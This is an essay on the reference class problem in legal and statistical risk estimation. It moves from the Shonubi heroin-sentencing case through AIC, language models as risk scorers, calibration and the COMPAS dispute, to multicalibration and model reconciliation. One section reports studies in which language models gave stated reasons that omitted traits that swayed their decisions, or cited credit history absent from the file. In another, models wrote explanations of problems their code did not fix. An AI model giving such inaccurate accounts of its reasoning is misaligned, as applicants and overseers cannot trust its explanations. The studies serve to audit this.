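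In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1997) called the shorter sentence just but disagreed with the reasoning, because federal law lets a sentencing judge consider any relevant evidence and has no category of "specific" evidence. Bolinger reports in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* that the legal scholar Peter Tillers found the distinction "almost unintelligible" and argued that it would also exclude inferences from a person's own past behaviour. The first appeal supports this argument, since the court had refused to infer Shonubi's earlier loads from his last one.

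### Why not toll collectors?

The philosopher Mark Colyvan, with Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, defended the appeal court in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001). According to Bolinger, they stressed how hard it is to establish the right class and how weakly the statistics were connected to Shonubi's own choices. Shonubi belonged to many classes besides Nigerian couriers at one airport. One was heroin couriers in general, and those at other airports may have carried different amounts. Another was toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, who presumably import almost no heroin.

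The toll collectors are easy to dismiss as a reference class. Tillers (2004) points out in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* that Weinstein used the statistics to set Shonubi's punishment, not to decide whether he was guilty. Once a court accepts that a man smuggled heroin on eight trips, the average for toll collectors leaves out the most important thing the court knows about him. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, likewise considers it reasonable to believe in advance that being a Nigerian drug courier is relevant to the amount of heroin and that collecting tolls isn't.

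Divisions within the class of couriers are harder to dismiss. Experienced couriers may carry more than beginners, and people with a steady wage may take smaller risks than people without one. Either division could have changed Shonubi's sentence.

### Choosing between two proposals

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that a court can settle such disputes by choosing the better of the two classes the parties propose, without finding the best possible class. Statisticians already have methods for this, because they often choose between a simple model and a complicated one. In Cheng's view, using too narrow a class is a form of overfitting, like drawing a curve that bends to pass through every data point.

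Franklin reports that Cheng recommends the Akaike Information Criterion or a similar formula:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L, the likelihood, measures how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the model. The method selects the model with the lower AIC. Each extra quantity adds two points to the AIC, so the method selects a more complicated model only if its better fit lowers the AIC by more than the added points.

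In an invented version of the dispute, the prosecution treats the 117 couriers as one class. The defence finds that 20 of them had steady jobs, as Shonubi did, and proposes dividing the couriers by employment. We assume the loads follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 175 grams overall and an equal spread within the two groups.

| | One class | Divided by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 432 g | 350 g with jobs, 449 g without |
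| k | 2 (one average, one spread) | 3 (two averages, one spread) |
| −2 ln L | 1,540.6 | 1,535.2 |
| AIC | 1,544.6 | 1,541.2 |
| Estimate for Shonubi's eight trips | 3,452 g | 2,877 g |

The defence wins by 3.4 points, and the estimate falls below 3 kilograms. If the employed couriers had averaged 390 grams instead of 350, the fit would have improved by only 1.4 points, less than the two-point penalty, and the prosecution would have won.

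### What a score of fit leaves out

Two years before Cheng's proposal, the evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued that the choice of class would "be the subject of argument and, ultimately, judgment". Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, replied that researchers who analyse evidence mathematically had never assumed that one correct class could be found without judgement. That is a fair defence of using statistics in court. But Cheng claims that the choice can be relatively objective, and Allen and Pardo's position suggests two objections to that claim.

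The first is that the available data limit which classes anyone can compare. The defence could propose dividing the couriers by employment only if the records listed their jobs. AIC can also compare only models fitted to the same cases. Nobody had weighed the loads of couriers who got through, so no score calculated from the 117 could show how far those loads differed from the ones inspectors found.

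The second objection is that a good score doesn't prove a trait is relevant. A trait with no connection to the size of the load will still improve the fit by more than two points about 16% of the time, by chance. A lawyer who tries ten such traits has about an 82% chance of finding at least one that passes, and can then present only that one. A lawyer can easily find ten plausible traits, so this could happen even if Cheng is right that the parties will avoid absurd classes that a jury wouldn't accept, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi.

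Somebody therefore has to bring in knowledge from outside the data. *The Material Theory of Induction* similarly argues, in discussing AIC, that a preference for simplicity stands in for background facts. Franklin would have experts give evidence on which traits matter and let the other side cross-examine them. Franklin also doubts that counting parameters is the best way to prevent overfitting, since some very complicated models predict well. An alternative is cross-validation, which leaves out some of the known cases and checks how well each model predicts them.

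The case of the young nurse who applied for a loan shows another limit of Cheng's method. Suppose the lender divides its 10,000 past borrowers by age, which puts her risk at 12%, and she proposes dividing them into nurses and others, which puts it at 2%. AIC is about 3,887 for the lender's model and 3,964 for hers, so the lender's model is better by 77 points and the lender refuses the loan. But only about one of those points comes from the 12 young nurses, and the rest come from how well the models fit everybody else. Age is the better way to divide the borrowers as a whole, but the comparison provides very little information about nurses under 25. Franklin accepts that the problem remains unsolved when two classes conflict and their overlap is too small to use.

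### Accuracy and autonomy

Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, argues that searching for a better class misses the point of the appeal court's demand for specific evidence. In Kotsoglou's view, the rule expresses the political and moral value of personal autonomy, and people should answer for what they have done, not for what other members of a group have done, even if the group's statistics are accurate. Kotsoglou calls the rule a bulwark against automated decisions that seriously affect individuals.

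This explains the result better than accuracy does, because counting zero grams for seven smuggling trips was almost certainly inaccurate. But it goes beyond Newman's reasoning, which relied on the severity of the guidelines. Tillers thinks some inferences from group membership are unavoidable, but he also accepts that a society may sometimes have to give up a useful inference on principle. He adds that something is a principle only if people will accept a loss to uphold it. In this case, the loss was that the sentence probably left most of the heroin uncounted.

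The boundary of the rule is still unclear. Bolinger notes that even eyewitness evidence depends on generalisations, such as how unlikely it is that somebody else matched the description. Bolinger gives more weight to whether evidence traces to a person's voluntary behaviour. By that standard, the prosecution's class was mixed, because Shonubi had chosen to swallow heroin but not to be Nigerian. The prosecution could have met part of the autonomy objection by using couriers of every nationality, if it had their records.

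Kotsoglou's argument is also hard to extend from past conduct to forecasts. The government could in principle have found Shonubi's accounts, but no lender can have records of a default that hasn't happened yet. If the rule were applied strictly to lending, it would prevent nearly all credit scoring. A literal reading of the Finnish tribunal's decision against Svea would do the same.

### What a challenger needs

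Shonubi's lawyers could attack the prosecution's class because they knew what it was. They had their own expert, and the court heard the drug weights and the method of calculation. A person scored by a model may have a legal right to contest the decision but no way to propose a better class. The nurse could correct a wrong date of birth if she saw her file. But to argue that the lender should class her as a nurse, she would need to know how other nurses had repaid their loans, and the lender would need to have recorded those borrowers' jobs.

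The lender wouldn't have to show her the files of other customers. It could run the comparison she asked for and publish the counts. It should also disclose how many other ways of dividing its borrowers it had tried, since a model chosen from hundreds may have scored best partly by luck. Cheng's approach would then be useful for rejecting a class that clearly fits worse, if both sides could also test the models on the people they disagreed about.

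With only 12 young nurses in the records, such a test might be inconclusive, and somebody would have to decide which side the uncertainty should count against. It counted against the government in Shonubi's case because the government had to prove the amount of heroin, but it counts against the nurse because the lender can refuse her without proving that she is likely to default.

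## A language model asked for a person's risk

Shonubi's lawyers knew that the prosecution had compared him with 117 couriers. A lender that pastes an applicant's file into a general-purpose language model and asks for her chance of default gets a number with no stated comparison group. The lender may not specify a population, a period or a definition of default, so the answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the question. Rewording the question can therefore change the implicit reference class.

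Suppose two lenders receive identical files, but 5% of borrowers default at one and 20% at the other because their loans differ. A model that gives both lenders the same estimates must be badly calibrated for at least one of them. For this reason, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) began each prompt by stating that the data came from a 2018 survey of US residents. A conventional model doesn't need this statement, because its training data already define the population.

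Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models whether people in census records earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of the models ranked people well, but the form of the question changed the estimates. When GPT-4o mini had to pick one of two answers, the probabilities it assigned to them differed from the observed rates by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 5 points when the prompt asked for a probability directly.

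Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested models of the same generation on 316 tasks. Within a task, the models often overestimated the probability for everyone or underestimated it for everyone, even when they ranked people roughly correctly. We would expect this error from a model that has learned which traits raise a risk but not how common the outcome is in the population at hand.

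The order of questions can also affect a model's estimate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of them had just performed surgery. When the researchers first asked how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a 100% probability every time that the person who operated was the doctor. When they asked about those rates after it had given its estimate, the median estimate was 95%.

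### Changing one trait in the file

Researchers can look for an implicit class by changing one trait and keeping the rest of the file the same. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden in the Reasons* with 8,373 mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income replaced by those of a nearby, mostly White area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

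For applications from Hispanic areas of New York, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral 7B showed almost no difference. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

The files contained no credit scores or savings, so the models had little more than a few financial ratios and the neighbourhood to use. That may have inflated the effect. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that racial gaps in recommended mortgage rates were generally smaller when the prompt contained more financial information. Thin files have the same effect in ordinary credit scoring.

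Tests of larger models have found much less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the person's name. None of 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first among four candidates was at least as large as any ethnic difference they measured. The study could have missed small effects, especially in lending and triage rankings, and the models usually identified the more obvious tests as tests.

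Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no significant effect in 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models. Their estimates for opioid decisions were less precise than those for pain ratings, so moderate differences remain possible. But the choice of model mattered a great deal. The same White male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. This is an example of model multiplicity, which a hospital would miss if it checked only for racial differences.

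Other social traits seem to have larger effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, in which nine models judged 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social variations. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 500 cases, found no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit in which homelessness and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not.

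### How far a trait should move the estimate

A changed answer can be correct, because homelessness or a dusty job can affect someone's health. To judge the change, researchers need to know how much the trait predicts. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used simulated patients and set this themselves. Four models chose which of two patients to treat first. Wu and Xiao then gave one patient the values they would have had as a member of another, unnamed group, and measured how much the probability of choosing that patient changed.

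These group-linked values should have had no effect when they predicted nothing. A simple regression fitted to 80 example patients correctly showed no shift on average, but the estimates from language models given the same examples shifted by 21 to 29 percentage points. As Wu and Xiao made the values more predictive, the regression's shift rose to 23 points, while the language models' shifts hardly changed. DeepSeek's shift was 24 points when it should have been zero and 21 when the regression's was 23, so the second figure was about right only by coincidence.

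The size of the shift also depended on how the categories were labelled. Qwen3.7-max's answers shifted by 26.8 points when the worthless values appeared as "level 1" to "level 4", and by 10.1 points when the same categories had arbitrary two-letter codes. A hospital could therefore change who gets treated first by relabelling the categories in a column.

These models seem to rely more on general associations than on local data. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gives an example from criminal justice. GPT-4o mini tended to pick the defendant with the longer prior record as more likely to reoffend. That is sensible given much of the research on reoffending, but prior record did not predict reoffending in this set of defendants.

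### Reporting only the likeliest diagnosis

A model can also choose a bad class by treating its best guess as a fact. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, give an invented example of estimating the risk that a patient with chest discomfort will die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

| Possible cause | Probability of cause | Risk if this is the cause | Contribution to total risk |
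|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux or similar | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05 points |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02 points |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.70 points |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.80 points |
| Torn aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.00 points |
| Total | 100% | | 5.57% |

The total comes from the formula

risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ,

where each q is the probability of a cause and each r is the base rate of the outcome among patients who have it. A system that passes on only "reflux" puts the patient wholly in the first class, and the risk appears to be 0.1%. If an insurer paid for a scan at a risk of 2% or more, it would refuse this patient, although the full calculation gives a risk more than 50 times as high.

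The mistake is to confuse patients who have reflux with patients the model labels as having it. The second group includes people with undetected heart attacks and torn aortas. A hospital could correct the average by measuring the death rate in that group and using it instead. But the hospital would still give this patient the same risk estimate as one with a 52% chance of reflux and a 48% chance of muscle pain, whose risk is only 0.1%.

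Sometimes the label does no harm. Suppose a breast scan is either "probably benign", with a 1% risk of cancer, or mildly suspicious, with a 6% risk, and the threshold for further tests is 2%. If "probably benign" has a probability of 90%, the combined risk is 1.5%, so the patient doesn't need further tests, and going by the label gives the same result. If the probability is 70%, the combined risk is 2.5%, and a patient who should have further tests would miss them because of the label.

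The formula still has a reference class problem, because it assumes that the base rate for each diagnosis applies to this patient, whatever else the doctor knows. If the patient with chest pain is young and fit, and the risk with acute coronary syndrome is 5% instead of 15%, the total risk falls to 3.8%. The probabilities of the diagnoses also depend on the population. Humpherys and Jones calculate that a scan with a 70% chance of being "probably benign" at a clinic where 90% of scans are in that category would have a 28% chance at a clinic where 60% are.

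Language models may be prone to this error because of how they reason. *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of predicting deaths in hospital, found that the models' written reasoning typically argues for one outcome instead of weighing the evidence on both sides.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A user can ask a language model which group it used, but the answer may not identify what affected the estimate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for traits that changed models' decisions but did not appear among their stated reasons. In a test with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file listed a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of responses cited religion. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model treated the ratio as a decisive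 problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The hidden effects were mostly small, and those involving race and gender in hiring favoured Black applicants and women. In many other cases the models did cite the trait. But an applicant who received the explanation about debt could not have known that religion had affected the decision.

Agarwal and colleagues found that models gave reasons with no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in 57.9% of refusals for Hispanic areas of Illinois and 49.6% for the matched White areas, although the prompt contained no credit history. These figures count only applications the model refused in both versions. Mistral 7B had shown almost no gap in its decisions, so a lender that compared only refusal rates would have cleared it. Yet it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of such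 refusals for Hispanic areas of New York, against 7.7% for the matched areas.

Conversely, a model may cite a class that had little influence on its answer. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) prints a model's reasoning about a defendant, which begins by stating that African-American defendants have a higher risk of reoffending. The model then considers his short record and rates his risk as moderate. The text doesn't show how much the opening sentence contributed to that rating. To find out, researchers would have to change the defendant's race in the file and rerun it many times.

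In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code for risk tools in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The tools had to estimate what happens to people without intervention, but many people in the records got help. Patients who start taking statins after their risk assessment create the same difficulty. Without guidance, the newer models used a suitable method, such as learning only from people who got no help, in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses.

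In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't fix it. Some explanations openly stated that the code predicted outcomes under past decisions, so a careful reader would have learned that the tool used the wrong class.

### What a language model can do that a fixed score cannot

A credit score is a single number produced by a fixed method. A language model with access to the lender's records could calculate default rates for borrowers under 25, for nurses and for young nurses, and show how few cases the last rate is based on. It could also search for published statistics and explain why they differ. The young nurse could then ask for another comparison, which she can't do with a scorecard.

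Some evidence suggests that models can use such comparisons well. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers gave models the success rates of various AI systems on cybersecurity tasks and asked them to estimate the rate for a system left out of the data. The two leading models' estimates were well calibrated, with average errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But software on a standard test is easier to compare than people are. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) describes a system that gives cancer patients individual estimates instead of one rate for everyone with their diagnosis. The system's accuracy varied between cancers and between institutions.

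Merely telling a model to think about base rates doesn't seem to help much. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 prompts on 100 questions about events such as elections and economic changes. The average squared error was about 0.21 overall. A prompt to start from the base rate reduced the error by 0.011, and one about multiple reference classes reduced it by 0.004, but neither gain was statistically significant. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning increased the error by 0.030. The study tested 2024 models on forecasting events, so newer models, or models assessing a person, might respond differently. The base-rate prompt also didn't supply a rate, so the model had to estimate it.

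More specific instructions worked much better in Zhang and Coston's study. When the prompt stated what to predict, the necessary assumption and the method, 99% to 100% of responses used a suitable procedure. The newer models nearly always did so even when the prompt described only the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions.

A lender would therefore do better to have the model write and run a calculation on the lender's records than to paste examples into a prompt and ask for a number. In Wu and Xiao's test, a simple regression learned from 80 examples what the language models did not, and a language model can easily write such a regression. The lender could then check the code to see which borrowers the calculation included, without relying on the model's explanation of its answer.

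## Whether one model can be right about many classes at once

Even when a lender uses a regression it can read and check, other models may fit the same records equally well and give an applicant a different risk, which is called model multiplicity. Computer scientists have developed methods for correcting a model on many overlapping classes and for reconciling models that disagree, and some of them present these methods as an answer to the reference class problem.

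### Equally good models that disagree

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used data on 6,087 patients with leg symptoms, 1,146 of whom had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can be fatal if it reaches the lungs. They gave every model the same six facts about each patient: age, sex, active cancer, any earlier thrombosis, the result of a D-dimer blood test, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. Three of the models, an ordinary logistic regression, a ridge regression and a neural network, had an AUC of 0.84, which means each had an 84% chance of giving a higher risk to a random patient with a clot than to a random patient without one.

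Patient 195 had a risk of 0.028 according to the ridge regression, 0.012 according to the neural network and 0.011 according to the ordinary regression. The threshold was 0.02, which is low because missing a clot is so dangerous. The patient therefore counts as a possible case under the ridge regression but not under the other two models.

The models used the same variables, so they must differ in how they use data from other patients. Ridge regression is a form of shrinkage with all patients as the parent class. It pulls estimates towards the average, which was 19% here, and this probably explains why it gave a low-risk patient the highest of the three figures.

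Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they had used to fit them, so the AUCs may be slightly too high. Two other models gave patient 195 risks of 0% and 10%, but these models were less well calibrated, so a doctor would have a reason to discount them. A doctor would have no such simple reason to choose between the ordinary regression and the neural network, which also disagree about some patients near the threshold.

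Even how researchers tune a model can change its estimates for individuals. Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, built 180 models from Dutch primary care records to predict dementia, lung cancer and bowel cancer. For each disease and type of algorithm, they built 15 models that differed only in the performance measure used to choose settings such as the depth of a tree. The models generally performed similarly overall, but many gave the same patient very different risks. But some of the disagreement was between models of unequal quality. With AdaBoost, the versions that ranked patients by risk most accurately were the worst calibrated.

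*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated heart risk scores. For at least 60% of the people who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

### Calibration within groups and the COMPAS dispute

One way to choose between models is to require them to be accurate about particular groups. A model is *calibrated within groups* if, for every risk estimate r and every group d on a chosen list,

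P(outcome | estimate = r, group = d) = r.

If the classes on the list are Black defendants and White defendants, then 60% of the defendants in each class with an estimate of 60% must go on to reoffend.

This property became prominent in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the White defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

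Both claims can be true of the same tool. Suppose it gives each person an estimate of either 60% or 20%, and is calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an estimate of 60% | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders among them | 300 | 120 |
| People with an estimate of 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders among them | 100 | 160 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with an estimate of 60% | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |

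An estimate of 60% is equally reliable in both groups, but people in Group A who won't reoffend are three times as likely to receive it. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this kind of conflict is general. If a tool is calibrated within two groups, its average scores for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders can't both match across the groups unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

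Many philosophers and legal scholars therefore had to decide which property mattered more. Defenders of calibration made the attractive argument that a score calibrated by race means the same thing for everyone, so a judge can take it at face value. If a score of 60% instead corresponded to a rate of 70% for one race and 50% for another, the judge would have a reason to adjust it by race.

### What a calibrated score means for one person

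In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that calibration by race can't give scores the same meaning, because people belong to many groups. In Hu's example, everybody has a score of 8, which stands for a risk of 80%. The eight subgroups are equally large, and the outcome occurs at these rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
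| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age, and by both together, because the rate in each of those groups is 80%. But the rate is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily, a 20-year-old White woman, has a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if we class her by race or age, 67.5% if we class her by sex, and 70% if we use all three. A judge who wants to know what the score means for Emily must first choose a class, even though calibration by race was supposed to make that unnecessary.

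Adding sex to the list would fix this table but not the general problem. For any imperfect tool, we can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong, and the tool will be miscalibrated for that group. Hu concludes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group.

That conclusion is correct, but it relies on groups that nobody can identify in advance, such as "people with a score of 8 who will not reoffend". These resemble the contrived class of "jaundiced patients without hepatitis, plus Eric". If we count only the groups that race, age and sex can define, an imperfect tool can be calibrated within all of them by giving each of the eight subgroups its own rate. This is harder in practice because real records contain many more than three facts, so most possible subgroups are too small to measure.

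Defenders of calibration can also concede that calibration by race doesn't determine Emily's risk, and claim only that it ensures a judge who knows her score learns nothing more about that risk from her race. This is probably their best reply, since it identifies a specific fault that calibration prevents. In response to similar claims, Hu argues that a promise about the average member of a group is little comfort to an individual.

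The table also shows the limits of the modest claim, which holds for a judge who knows only the score and the defendant's race. Judges nearly always know more. Among women with a score of 8, the rate is 70% for Black women and 65% for White women, so race becomes informative again once the judge knows the defendant's sex. Calibration by race is still a useful check, because a large gap between races would be a good reason to investigate a tool.

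### Correcting a model class by class

If calibration on one set of groups isn't enough, an obvious response is to calibrate on many more. In 2018 Ursula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum showed how to make a model approximately calibrated on a long list of overlapping classes, which they called *multicalibration*. In outline, the method is:

1. List the classes that matter. Some can depend on the model's own output, such as "nurses to whom the model gives a risk of about 5%".
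2. Find a class in which the average estimate differs from the observed rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
3. Add the difference to the estimate of everyone in that class.
4. Repeat until every class on the list is within the tolerance.

Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by

(share of people in the class) × (observed rate − average estimate)².

The squared error can't fall below zero, and each correction to a sizeable class reduces it by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end.

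The lender with 10,000 past borrowers could start by estimating everyone's risk of default at 5%, the overall rate. The table shows the first three corrections and how they change the estimate for a nurse under 25.

| Class corrected | Average estimate | Observed rate | Correction in points | Estimate for young nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 5.0% | 12.0% | +7.0 | 12.0% |
| Nurses | 5.2% | 2.0% | −3.2 | 8.8% |
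| All borrowers | 5.6% | 5.0% | −0.6 | 8.2% |

The first correction reduces the squared error by 0.1 × 0.07² = 0.00049, from a starting value of 0.0475. Correcting the estimates for one class can make those for another less accurate. After the first two corrections, for example, the model predicts too many defaults overall. These side effects shrink as the lender continues, and the estimates converge. The model then matches the observed default rates for borrowers overall, under-25s and nurses, and gives the young nurse a risk of 9.5%. The lender refuses her because its threshold is 8%.

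Multicalibration can handle long lists of classes because the data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. It also needs more data as the smallest class gets rarer, which is the old conflict between using a narrow class and estimating its rate precisely. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point to medical applications in which multicalibration improved predictions, but stress that it doesn't lead to a unique model.

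For example, the lender could correct each class by multiplying its members' odds of default instead of adding percentage points. This is equally reasonable, and the resulting model matches the same three rates exactly. But it puts the young nurse's risk at 5.5%, so she gets the loan. The two models differ materially for only 12 borrowers. For all the others, they differ by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so no class of a few hundred people could show which model is better.

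### Using disagreement to find the errors

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's own method, called Reconcile, needs no list of classes. It takes two models and uses their disagreements to find a class on which at least one of them is wrong:

1. Find everyone for whom the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance.
2. Divide these people into those to whom the first model gives the higher risk and those to whom the second does.
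3. In each part, compare the observed rate with each model's average estimate, using records that neither model has learned from.
4. Choose the part and the model for which a correction would reduce squared error most, and add the difference to that model's estimates there.
5. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance for only a small share of people.

The division in step 2 is necessary because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did between the two intensive-care models that Stern discussed. In a part where the first model's predictions are always higher by more than the tolerance, its average is too. The observed rate can't be close to both averages, so at least one average is wrong by more than half the tolerance. This holds whether or not individuals have true risks.

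Reconcile can be applied to the dispute between a lender who wants to class the young nurse by age and the nurse, who wants to be classed by occupation. The two models' estimates differ by more than the tolerance of five percentage points for all 1,000 borrowers under 25, and the age model's estimate is always higher. The age model's estimates for this group average 12%, and the occupation model's average 5.1%. If fresh records also show a default rate of 12%, the occupation model's estimates are too low on average, and Reconcile raises each of them by 6.9 points. The occupation model's estimate for the nurse rises from 2% to 8.9%. The models then differ by no more than five points for any borrower, so the procedure stops, and the nurse is refused under either model.

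The correction makes the occupation model much better at predicting defaults among people under 25. But only 12 of the 1,000 people who provided the evidence were nurses, so the nurse lost her low estimate almost entirely because of how non-nurses behaved.

### How much data agreement takes

Roth and Tolbert give an illustration in which the initial models have a squared error of at most 0.1. The aim is for them to agree within five percentage points on 95% of people, with 95% confidence. The number of rounds then scales as

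0.1 / 0.05³ = 800,

and the number of records as

√0.1 × ln(1/0.05) / 0.05^3.5 ≈ 34,000.

Neither figure depends on how complex the models are or how many facts they use about each person, even though adding facts normally makes it harder to find enough similar people. The formulas leave out constants, so they show how the requirements grow, but a lender can't use them to calculate how many records to collect.

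Roth and colleagues' 2023 theorem includes the constants, although it uses data less efficiently. With the same settings, it allows up to 25,600 rounds. Its guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the models disagree about no more than 10% of people would require about a billion records. These are worst-case figures, and tests on real data suggest that the models usually agree much sooner.

Behzad, Casacuberta, Tolbert and colleagues tested Reconcile on pairs of models trained on five public data sets, including COMPAS and German credit records (*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, 2025). In 4,517 runs, the procedure never took more than seven rounds, and it nearly always eliminated disagreements larger than the tolerance. The models' errors also generally fell. But the tolerance was 20 percentage points, which is too wide for most lenders to use, since two models would count as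 agreeing if one put an applicant's risk at 3% and the other at 20%.

A variant of pairwise reconciliation has achieved closer agreement. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) took 25 good models for each of four data sets and counted disagreements of more than five percentage points. The variant reduced the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8%, with little loss of accuracy on any data set and a gain on three. Some of this agreement comes from the design, since a correction can pull a model towards the average of all 25 as well as towards the observed outcomes.

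Haghighat and colleagues also point out that reconciliation can't find an error that all the models share, because the models don't disagree about it. The researchers therefore add a step that compares each model's estimates with the outcomes of similar people. This requires choosing a measure of similarity, which is another way of choosing a reference class.

A further, more worrying optional step applies when the models jointly predict one outcome and the opposite happens. It treats the case as an outlier and reverses the recorded outcome in the training data. In lending, this could record someone who unexpectedly repaid as a defaulter, and so remove evidence that the models had misjudged people like them.

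The order of corrections can also affect accuracy. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled a series of models one after another, the final squared error on one data set was 0.155 in one order and 0.146 in another. Averaging the models was sometimes more accurate. Reconcile did better when some of the models were useless, whereas two or three models that guessed at random could ruin a majority vote.

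Behzad and colleagues also argue that Reconcile helps minorities, because a model that is accurate about a minority can correct one that isn't. To test this, they replaced one model's estimates for a racial minority with random numbers, and reconciliation with a better model repaired most of the damage. But their theorem covers only groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population, where ε is the tolerance and α is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree. At the experiments' settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that means at least 97% of the population.

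### Who is left out

Agreement within a tolerance doesn't guarantee the same decision. If the tolerance were five percentage points, the three risks for patient 195 would already count as agreeing, since they differ by less than two points. Reducing the tolerance to half a point would multiply the maximum number of rounds by 100, and two models could still estimate a patient's risk at 1.9% and 2.1%, on opposite sides of the threshold. Behzad and colleagues mention an extension by Du, Ngo and Wu that makes models agree on the best action as well as on the probability, which is closer to what a doctor needs.

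Models will still disagree about some people after any finite number of corrections. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is among the last 1% of people about whom the models disagree. They accept that they can say nothing about his true probability, but argue that such cases are rare enough for an organisation to send them to a panel of experts or use the more favourable estimate. This is reasonable when there are few such cases, but if models still disagree about 5% of a million applicants, there will be 50,000 of them.

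Those cases may also be concentrated in particular groups. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the models still disagree about 5% of people, the guarantee allows their average estimates for a group that makes up 10% of the population to differ by up to 55 percentage points. For groups smaller than about 5% of the population, it sets no limit. The disagreements may be spread more evenly in practice, but someone would have to check whether they are.

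The guarantee also applies only to the population that the records represent. A bank could reconcile two models on its past borrowers, but the models could still give different predictions for people it had refused or a new kind of applicant.

Both models may also share a bad choice of variables or outcome. Two models of reoffending could agree perfectly about who will be arrested but be wrong about who will commit a crime. Roth and colleagues consider the objection that a record might omit something important about a person, and reply that the user can add it without needing more data to reconcile the models. But somebody has to know that it matters and record it for enough people. If neither model has information about broken legs, comparing them won't reveal that Professor Glotz's broken leg will keep him from the cinema.

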